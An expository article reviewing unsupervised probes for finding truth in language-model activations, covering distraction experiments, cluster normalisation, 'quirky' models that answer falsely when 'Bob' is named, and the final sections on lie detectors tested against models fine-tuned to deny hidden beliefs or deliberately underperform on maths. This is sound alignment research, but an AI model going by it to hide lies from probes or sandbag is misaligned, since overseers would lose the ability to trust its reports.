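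Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments on LLaMA 30b show that a network can have a low CCS loss without finding truth. At the fourth-last layer, their small neural network had a loss of 0.003 and an accuracy of 57%. Its average output was 0.99 for plain statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so it separated statements by whether they were negated. At the eighth-last layer, the loss was 0.013 and the accuracy 50%, but the average outputs were 0.39 for plain statements and 0.60 for negated ones, so the network had found something other than negation or truth.

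### Inserting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested what unlabelled methods find, using film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and texts to sort by topic. Their models were Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They fitted CCS, difference PCA and k-means (which splits the differences into two clusters), with 50 random starts each. For prompts with an inserted property, they scored each probe against both the correct answers and that property.

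The first experiment appended "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. On film reviews in Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on sentiment. Difference PCA and k-means separated the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs instead, and many CCS runs did so perfectly. On the topic texts in Chinchilla, however, truth remained the first principal component, so difference PCA still found it. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, though some of its CCS runs also separated the pairs by the inserted word.

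Real datasets rarely contain anything so artificial, so the second experiment inserted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. In most models and datasets, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after a single mention of the opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may represent whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the answer word, rather than the opinion itself.

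In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Each method then classified a new text that Alice had not commented on. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS runs in Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, and those runs remained accurate on other topics. Difference PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods in T5-FLAN-XXL. This is weaker evidence than the first two experiments provide, but here no single inserted word marked the pairs.

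The fourth experiment changed only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". The gain was largest for difference PCA and k-means. Without labels, a researcher cannot tell which wording to use.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and difference PCA. If two classifiers with accuracies a and b made independent errors, they would agree on a share

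ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate. CCS and difference PCA always agreed more than this. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency term in CCS contributes little. The comparison sets a low bar, though, because any two reasonable classifiers will agree more than independent ones if some questions are easier than others.

Canavan and colleagues have since repeated the test with more natural distractions on Llama 3.1 8B. In one dataset, each political statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance, and the prompt specified which to predict. Most methods did well when the prompt specified stance and badly when it specified correctness. For another test, they altered solutions to maths problems by adding a character who agreed with the solution, adding extra punctuation, or changing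 the tense. The more salient the distraction, the more accuracy fell. Combining several unlabelled predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

### How a shared word can reverse

The random-word result is surprising because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so subtracting their activations should cancel it. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, attributed the result to the exclusive-or of the word and the answer. The exclusive-or of two conditions holds when exactly one of them does. If we write each condition as +1 or −1, the exclusive-or is their product, up to a sign. The table gives this product for the random words and the sentiment of the review.

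| Property of the question | Text that ends in "positive" | Text that ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |
| Favourable review | +1 | −1 |
| Unfavourable review | −1 | +1 |

In the first two rows, the product reverses within every pair even though the word stays the same. Centring doesn't remove the product if the two words are equally common, as in the earlier example of film and book questions.

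The last two rows, which describe truth, are identical to the first two. "The sentiment is positive" is true of a favourable review and false of an unfavourable one, so its truth is also a product of a property of the question and the answer word. Any rule that removes all such products would therefore remove truth too.

This explanation requires the model to represent the exclusive-or along its own direction, because a linear probe can't compute it from the word and the answer separately. Samuel Marks thought this so unlikely that he set out to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He took true and false statements about cities, with and without negation, and put "Alice:" before half and "Bob:" before the rest. The exclusive-or of the name and the negation has no obvious use, but linear probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could read it with perfect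 or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks then centred the negated and plain statements separately, as CCS does with the two sides of its pairs. A linear probe could no longer detect negation, but it could still read the exclusive-or.

Negation and the name appeared along the first and third principal components, but their exclusive-or was much weaker and became visible only from the sixth onward. This may be why the distractions had to be so prominent. One was a random word placed exactly where the probe reads the activation, and another was an opinion that had to be repeated several times for T5-FLAN-XXL.

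It is unclear how general the finding is. A commenter on Marks's post tried a similar test on another model and identified the name and a review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any exclusive-or direction by classifying three of the four combinations correctly. Marks found no fully satisfying explanation for why a model would compute these products.

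### Why the matrices can't settle it

The earlier model of yes/no pairs makes the problem precise. As before, s is +1 if "Yes" is right and −1 otherwise, and t is the offset between a true text and a false one. Let k be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, and let f be the corresponding offset for the exclusive-or. The activations are

x+ = u + a + (st + kf)/2

x− = u + b − (st + kf)/2,

where u is whatever the two texts share, including the inserted word, and a and b are the effects of the answer words. If s and k each take both values equally often, centring removes a and b, and the difference between the texts is st + kf. If s and k are also independent, and U is the covariance matrix of u, then

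S = 2U + (tt' + ff')/2

M = 2U − (tt' + ff')/2.

Any correlation between u and s or k cancels in both matrices. Swapping t and f therefore changes neither S nor M, so any method that uses only these matrices returns the same direction whether t or f is truth.

The matrices do contain the size of each offset. Suppose t and f are at right angles, and u doesn't vary along either. The eigenvalues of −M for the two directions are |t|²/2 and |f|²/2, so the variance-difference objective picks the longer offset, and so does difference PCA. The variance ratio gives both directions a score of 1, so it doesn't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unlabelled methods find the most prominent feature. For the variance-difference objective and difference PCA, the most prominent feature is roughly the one with the longest offset.

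CCS and k-means use more than covariances, but this doesn't necessarily help them distinguish t from f. If u is independent of both s and k, swapping t and f leaves the entire distribution of pairs unchanged. Schouten and Bloem point out that it is also useful for the method not to be specific to truth, because researchers can then use it to search for any feature they can build pairs around.

### Normalising within clusters

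In real data, u does depend on k, because it contains the inserted word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this dependence to remove the distraction. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. The average contains u but neither st nor kf, which cancel.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
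3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of each side separately and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Fit CCS or difference PCA to the result.

If one cluster contains only the Banana pairs, k is always 1 there and the difference is st + f. Centring then removes the constant offset f and leaves st, provided that "Yes" is right in half of the cluster's pairs.

The next table gives average accuracies (in per cent) on film reviews for Mistral-7B at layer 24. Laurito and colleagues used clusters only to fit the probes and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so that the direction could also work on questions outside the clusters.

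| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with clusters | 77 | 77 |
| Difference PCA | 51 | 68 |
| Difference PCA with clusters | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 94 | 85 |

Clustering helped a great deal with random words and also improved accuracy in the other models tested. But it barely helped difference PCA with Alice's opinion, and accuracy remained clearly below that of the labelled probe in every case.

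These experiments also only partly replicated the original effects of distractions. Alice's stated opinion lowered CCS's accuracy in Mistral-7B, but few of the probes predicted that opinion, so most of them must have found something else. In three models, the implied opinion had no comparable effect, and CCS was accurate with or without clustering.

The method depends on the pair averages containing no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but say that it needs more study. It may not hold for reviews, because the average contains the review itself, and the review's sentiment determines which answer is right. If the algorithm put favourable and unfavourable reviews in different clusters, s would be constant within each cluster, and centring would remove truth along with the distraction. Even a cluster in which 90% of the reviews are favourable would keep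 only 36% of the variance along t, by the earlier formula. The method therefore works best when the distraction determines the clusters and the answers are balanced within each one.

Clustering also doesn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, difference PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with the literal or professor prompt, with or without clustering. A labelled probe reached 81% with all three prompts, so the information was equally available each time but less prominent with the plain prompt. Laurito and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish the model's own knowledge from the views of a character it is simulating.

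### Many accurate probes

Burns and colleagues hoped that there would be only a few candidates. One way to count them is to fit a CCS probe, then a second at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Fabien Roger (2023) did this for 20 rounds in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, the first two probes fitted to all the datasets together reached 92% and 91%.

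Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs. Combinations of good candidates are often good too, so choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits, far more than the one bit needed to choose a direction's sign.

A member of the CCS team replied that two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space have many separating planes, so 20 directions need not be 20 features. In a simple example from the same discussion, every true text is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1), with 20 coordinates. Each coordinate axis classifies the texts perfectly and is at right angles to the others, even though the texts differ in only one way.

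In another experiment, Roger removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, and both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50% accuracy. The CCS team member took this as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. But removing that direction gives true and false texts the same average, so most linear classifiers would do little better than chance however many features there were. A commenter got the same result with artificial data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the answer. Neither experiment can therefore show how many features there are. Checking whether the 20 probes ever give different answers to the same question would be more informative, since directions that always give the same answers are equivalent for most purposes.

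Roger also found that CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text, which has a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. A CCS probe with such a high loss often rates both texts of a pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence. It can still be accurate, because the answer depends only on which text scores higher. The CCS team member considered the high loss unimportant because CCS needs no labels, so the questions of interest can always be included in the training data. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way of sorting questions into two groups, but a weaker defence of the claim that the groups represent truth, since with few pairs some direction fits any grouping of the training questions.

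### Checks to run on a new direction

The first four checks below require no labels for truth, so they also work on questions that nobody can answer.

1. **Insert a distraction.** Add one of two random words, or a character's random opinion, to both texts of each pair and refit. If the new answers follow the insertion, the method is ranking features by prominence on this dataset, and something unnoticed could have the same effect. Passing the test rules out only distractions of similar strength.

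2. **Compare the answers with other properties of the questions.** Useful candidates are length, topic, first word, negation, sentiment and any opinion in the prompt. With 600 pairs, agreement with an unrelated, evenly split property should be 50%, give or take a standard error of about two points. A figure of 60% needs an explanation. Use the answers for this, rather than the scores of single texts, because an exclusive-or with the answer word is invisible in the average score of a pair.

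3. **Refit under different conditions.** Change the random start, the wording of the instructions and the normalisation, with and without clusters, and count how many answers change. Two directions with a low cosine may still give the same answers. Also try adding a suffix after the answer. In Roger's experiments on GPT-J, "That's right!" lowered the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, while a full stop did not, and probes eight layers earlier coped better.

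4. **Measure the loss on new pairs.** For CCS, compare it with 0.2, the loss of the best constant output. A higher value means that the probe's probabilities are inconsistent on new questions, even if its answers happen to be right.

5. **Test the questions on which truth and a rival disagree.** This requires some labels. If the right answer is also the more positive one in 80% of pairs, a direction that follows sentiment is 80% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the remaining fifth. Report the accuracy on that fifth separately, next to the accuracy of random directions, which averaged 75% on some of Roger's easier datasets.

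6. **Change the activations along the direction.** Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for representing a property, from earlier work by Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Accuracy bears only on the first condition. To test the second, shift activations along the direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, and compare the effect with that of an equal shift along a rival direction, such as sentiment or the likelihood of the text.

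## Choosing the sign, and testing on models that answer falsely

Even if a direction passes all these checks, the fitting doesn't determine which of its two ends means "true". Identifying the right end requires extra information from labels or logic. A harder test is whether the direction still follows truth when the model's own answers are false, which is the case that matters for ELK.

### Why the sign is missing

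If Aw = λBw, then A(−w) = λB(−w), so w and −w are eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. The objectives also have the same value for both, because they consist of terms like w'Mw, in which the two minus signs cancel. Reversing w reverses every answer, so 80% accuracy becomes 20%.

The original CCS loss can differ between w and −w, as it did in the worked pair (0.080 and 0.041). Its confidence term favours low probabilities, so for a probe without a bias term, the loss on each pair is lower in the orientation where the pair's two scores have a negative sum. Swapping the two texts doesn't change the sum, so this preference doesn't depend on which text is true. Farquhar and colleagues call it an unmotivated bias and use a symmetric loss that removes it.

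A few labelled questions are usually enough to choose the sign. If a direction with the correct sign is right on 70% of questions, a single label gives the wrong sign 30% of the time. A majority vote over nine labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote over 25 labels about 2%. If the direction is only 55% accurate, it takes roughly 270 labels to reduce that risk to 5%.

The labelled questions also have to resemble the questions of interest. In their experiment with Alice's implied opinions, Farquhar and colleagues set the sign using only texts that weren't about companies, where Alice answered correctly. Probes that followed her opinion then scored below chance on texts about companies. If the researchers had set the sign using texts about companies, the same probes would have looked accurate on those texts and wrong on the rest.

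### A sign from conjunctions

Burns and colleagues describe a way to fix the sign without labels, in principle. Suppose two statements, x and x', fall at opposite ends of the direction. One is true and the other false, so "x and x'" is false and "x or x'" is true. The end where the conjunctions fall is therefore the false end.

Negation can't show which end of the direction means "true", because its rule stays the same if we swap "true" and "false" throughout. The same swap turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or", so a conjunction can show which end is which.

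The argument assumes that the direction represents truth, that the model works out whether the compound statement is true, and that the same direction separates true from false in both compound and simple statements. The last assumption is doubtful because truth directions often fail to transfer from simple statements to negated ones or to ones that require counting.

Suppose half the statements are true, and the direction is right on 80% of single statements and 80% of conjunctions, with independent errors. When the direction puts two statements at opposite ends, their conjunction is false 84% of the time, and about 70% of these conjunctions land at the false end. A few hundred of them would almost certainly give the right sign, without any labels. But if the direction is right on only 40% of conjunctions, just 43% land at the false end, and adding more conjunctions makes a wrong sign more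 likely.

Centring can also spoil the test. If we turn these conjunctions into yes/no pairs, the right answer to most of them is "No", so subtracting their own means would remove much of the truth signal. It is better to subtract means computed on the original, balanced questions.

### Choosing among several eigenvectors

On COPA, the useful direction was the second eigenvector, so one may need labels to choose a direction as well as its sign. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of labels that is always enough. Let a be an eigenvector's accuracy on all the questions of interest, and â its accuracy on n of them chosen at random. Then

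P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With five eigenvectors, the chance that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most five times this bound. Setting ε = 0.1 and the total risk to 5% gives

10e^(−0.02n) = 0.05, so n = ln(200) / 0.02 ≈ 265.

The same 265 labels are also enough to choose the signs, because −w has accuracy 1 − a and its estimate has the same error. If we choose the eigenvector and sign with the highest measured accuracy, their true accuracy is less than 0.2 below the best available. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 335 for 20 eigenvectors and 532 for 1,024. Estimating accuracy to within 0.05 instead of 0.1 would take four times as many labels, or 1,060 for five eigenvectors.

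Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. A normal approximation reduces the number of labels needed from 265 to about 170, but that is still about a third of COPA's 500 questions. With this many labels, it is also worth computing the mean-difference direction from them and comparing it with the chosen eigenvector.

The calculation assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of the questions of interest. In ELK they can't be, because labels exist only where people know the answer. On those questions, a direction for truth and a direction for what people believe give the same answers, so they have the same measured accuracy however many labels we collect. Choosing between eigenvectors therefore runs into the human simulator problem again.

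### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built models that give false answers under known conditions. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and a model trained on reviews calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

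In the main test, the experimenters fitted probes to the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a case where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but must rely on the probe for hard ones, where the model may answer falsely. The experimenters read each probe at the earliest layer where it did nearly as well on the kind of questions it was trained on as it did at its best layer.

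They report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers. The gap runs from an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe trained on Bob's answers, to 0.87, for a probe trained on correct answers and tested on hard questions in Alice's contexts. The last column of the table gives the recovered share as an approximate AUROC.

| Probe | Share of gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 |
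| Mean difference on pairs | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LDA | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Difference PCA | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Difference PCA, fitted to all questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS, fitted to all questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

On average, all the probes recovered some of the truth missing from the output, and the labelled ones recovered more, but the results varied widely between tasks. On reviews, CCS recovered 93% of the gap, about as much as the best labelled probe. On judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, CCS recovered 35%, compared with 86% for the best labelled probe.

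The last two rows are the most discouraging for unlabelled methods. These methods need no labels, so one can also fit them to hard questions and to Bob's contexts, which should be their main advantage. Doing so made both much worse, even though the experimenters used correct labels to set the sign. A likely reason is that mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts adds contrastive features, such as whether an answer is the one Bob would give.

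The unlabelled probes, CCS and difference PCA, did have an advantage: in later layers, they rarely followed the model's output when moved to Bob's contexts, whereas labelled probes sometimes did. Their performance in Bob's contexts also closely tracked their performance on the easy questions they had been fitted to, so people could predict it from questions they can check. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a labelled method that also tends to ignore context.

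Both unlabelled methods did much worse when the prompt wording varied. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with one prompt template and none of it with a mixture of templates. Difference PCA fell from 59% to 6%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52% and difference PCA to 64%. Logistic regression on pairs lost only four points with the mixture, so the activations still contained the information.

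Probes can also help identify answers that should not be trusted. Mallen and colleagues collected each probe's outputs at all layers, fitted a normal distribution to the outputs for Alice's easy questions, and measured how far those for new questions lay from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 using logistic regression on pairs and 0.90 using CCS. It worked less well on datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed Bob's answers, which suggests that it detected more than the name "Bob".

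These models are an easier test than ELK requires, because a name in the prompt marks the false answers and the models answer truthfully on the training questions. The experiments don't cover a model that never uses its representation of truth to answer but still gives correct answers wherever people can check.

### Adding paraphrases and labels

EleutherAI tried to improve on these results by adding terms to the eigenvalue problem. The method, VINC-S, is named after its four ingredients: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It starts with several paraphrases of each statement and averages their activations. With S and M computed from these averages, it takes the top eigenvector of

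αS − βP − γM + σD.

P is the average covariance among paraphrases of the same statement, so −βP penalises directions along which rewording a statement changes its score. D is the label term described earlier, which on its own gives the mean-difference direction. The four weights are zero or positive, and setting α = γ and the other two to zero gives difference PCA.

Including labels in this way doesn't determine the sign. D is a multiple of δδ', where δ is the mean difference, so it contributes a multiple of (w'δ)², which is the same for w and −w. The team therefore had to use labels again to choose the eigenvector's sign.

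As reported earlier, the gains on the quirky models were small. The best average AUROC over all layers was 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for difference PCA. The negation-consistency term, −γM, lowered this average, while paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. EleutherAI considers the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

Paraphrasing should still help against features of the wording, such as a word that appears in only some versions of a question, but it doesn't help against an opinion that stays the same however the question is phrased.

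### Beliefs of simulated characters

A language model that predicts text by many different people benefits from representing what each of them believes. Suppose it represents the probability q(x) that some character gives to a statement x. If the character is consistent, q(x) and q(not x) add up to one, paraphrases of x have the same q, and q(x and x') is never above q(x). Truth obeys the same rules, so no consistency test can distinguish the character's beliefs from the truth. The conjunction argument would still set a sign, but the end it labels "true" would be what the character believes.

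Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unlabelled methods, even ones that check more logical rules. The quirky models provide some evidence that such representations exist. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, then applied them in Alice's contexts. The probes didn't simply switch to the model's output there, which suggests that the model represents Bob's answers even when answering as Alice.

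Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that a model should have few truth-like features. A model may benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but would rarely benefit from representing what Bill Gates in particular would think of it, unless prompted to. One could then list all the truth-like features by repeating the search, each time looking for one unlike those already found. Burns guessed that choosing among them would take one to three bits of information, and considered even ten bits manageable.

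Burns also suggested a way to supply those bits without labels, using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these questions, the feature for human belief should give probabilities close to 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

A year later, Farquhar and colleagues disagreed that the list would be short. They pointed out that models can represent many features, and that the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are useful for predicting text on the internet. Nobody has settled how many such features there are, because Roger's 20 accurate probes may all have reflected the same one.

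The confidence test has weaknesses. People are often confident when they are wrong, so a feature for human belief may give confident scores on questions that people get wrong. Probes can also give confident scores where there is no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements and measured how much of the variance in each method's scores came from the maths. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the value judgements. For every method that used no labels for the task itself, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variance, although some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. The mixture was artificial, and some methods partly separated the two kinds of text by their source, but the result is evidence that confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge.

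It is also unclear whether a model playing a character has beliefs separate from the character's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing historical characters and compares statements believed in a character's era with statements false in that era. The aim is to distinguish a model that only plays a role from one that has taken on the character's beliefs.

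### Elicitation without labels since 2025

More recent methods often fine-tune or prompt the model instead of searching for one direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a method that looks for labels the model can predict from one another. This method was far more accurate than CCS on TruthfulQA. The paper also reports using it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, and this assistant did better than one trained in a similar way with human supervision.

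This method, too, finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. This failure is reasonable, but it means that researchers can't tell from agreement among the labels whether they answer the intended question.

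Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods still work when examples of one class are rare. The task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them without labels had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the 8B model the same probe reached only 0.67, while methods such as CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data. Simple labelled questions can therefore be more useful than unlabelled examples of the real task, but only in some models.

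Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People most want these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a method could follow the wrong feature for a long time.

### Probes tested on lies

When Burns and colleagues published CCS in 2022, they knew of no existing set-up for testing it on models that lie. Researchers have since built several and have mostly used them to test probes trained on labelled examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one design, in which a probe is trained on replies where the model either answers truthfully or follows an instruction to deceive. A reply counts as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right without that instruction. The probe is then tested on up to three other kinds of lie, which shows whether it detects lying in general or only obedience to that instruction.

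In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models had learned to tell in training. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One kind assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

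They tested three detectors that don't use the model's written reasoning. The first, the Apollo probe, is trained on activations on statements of fact under honest and deceptive instructions. The second uses the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?" The third uses the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes/no questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies.

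| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still ranks a lie above an honest reply about three quarters of the time, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance because the threshold no longer falls between the two groups. A detector that only compared replies would lose less accuracy, just as CCS can order the two texts in a pair without a good threshold.

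The detectors also fail for different reasons. When the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide what it assumed about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did badly, so they apparently don't transfer to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests fine-tuning caused its later drop.

Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The researchers also found that the Apollo probe caught 73.2% of lies with 1% false alarms, after they fixed an error in how the released code set the threshold. A prominent earlier result had reported at least 96%.

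A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But the experimenters had kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They needed a filter like this because a model that learns to output a falsehood may come to believe it, or may repeat it without representing it as false. In seven earlier families of models trained to deceive, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Showing that a model does not believe what it says is a form of lie detection, so experimenters can verify only lies that are already detectable in some setting.
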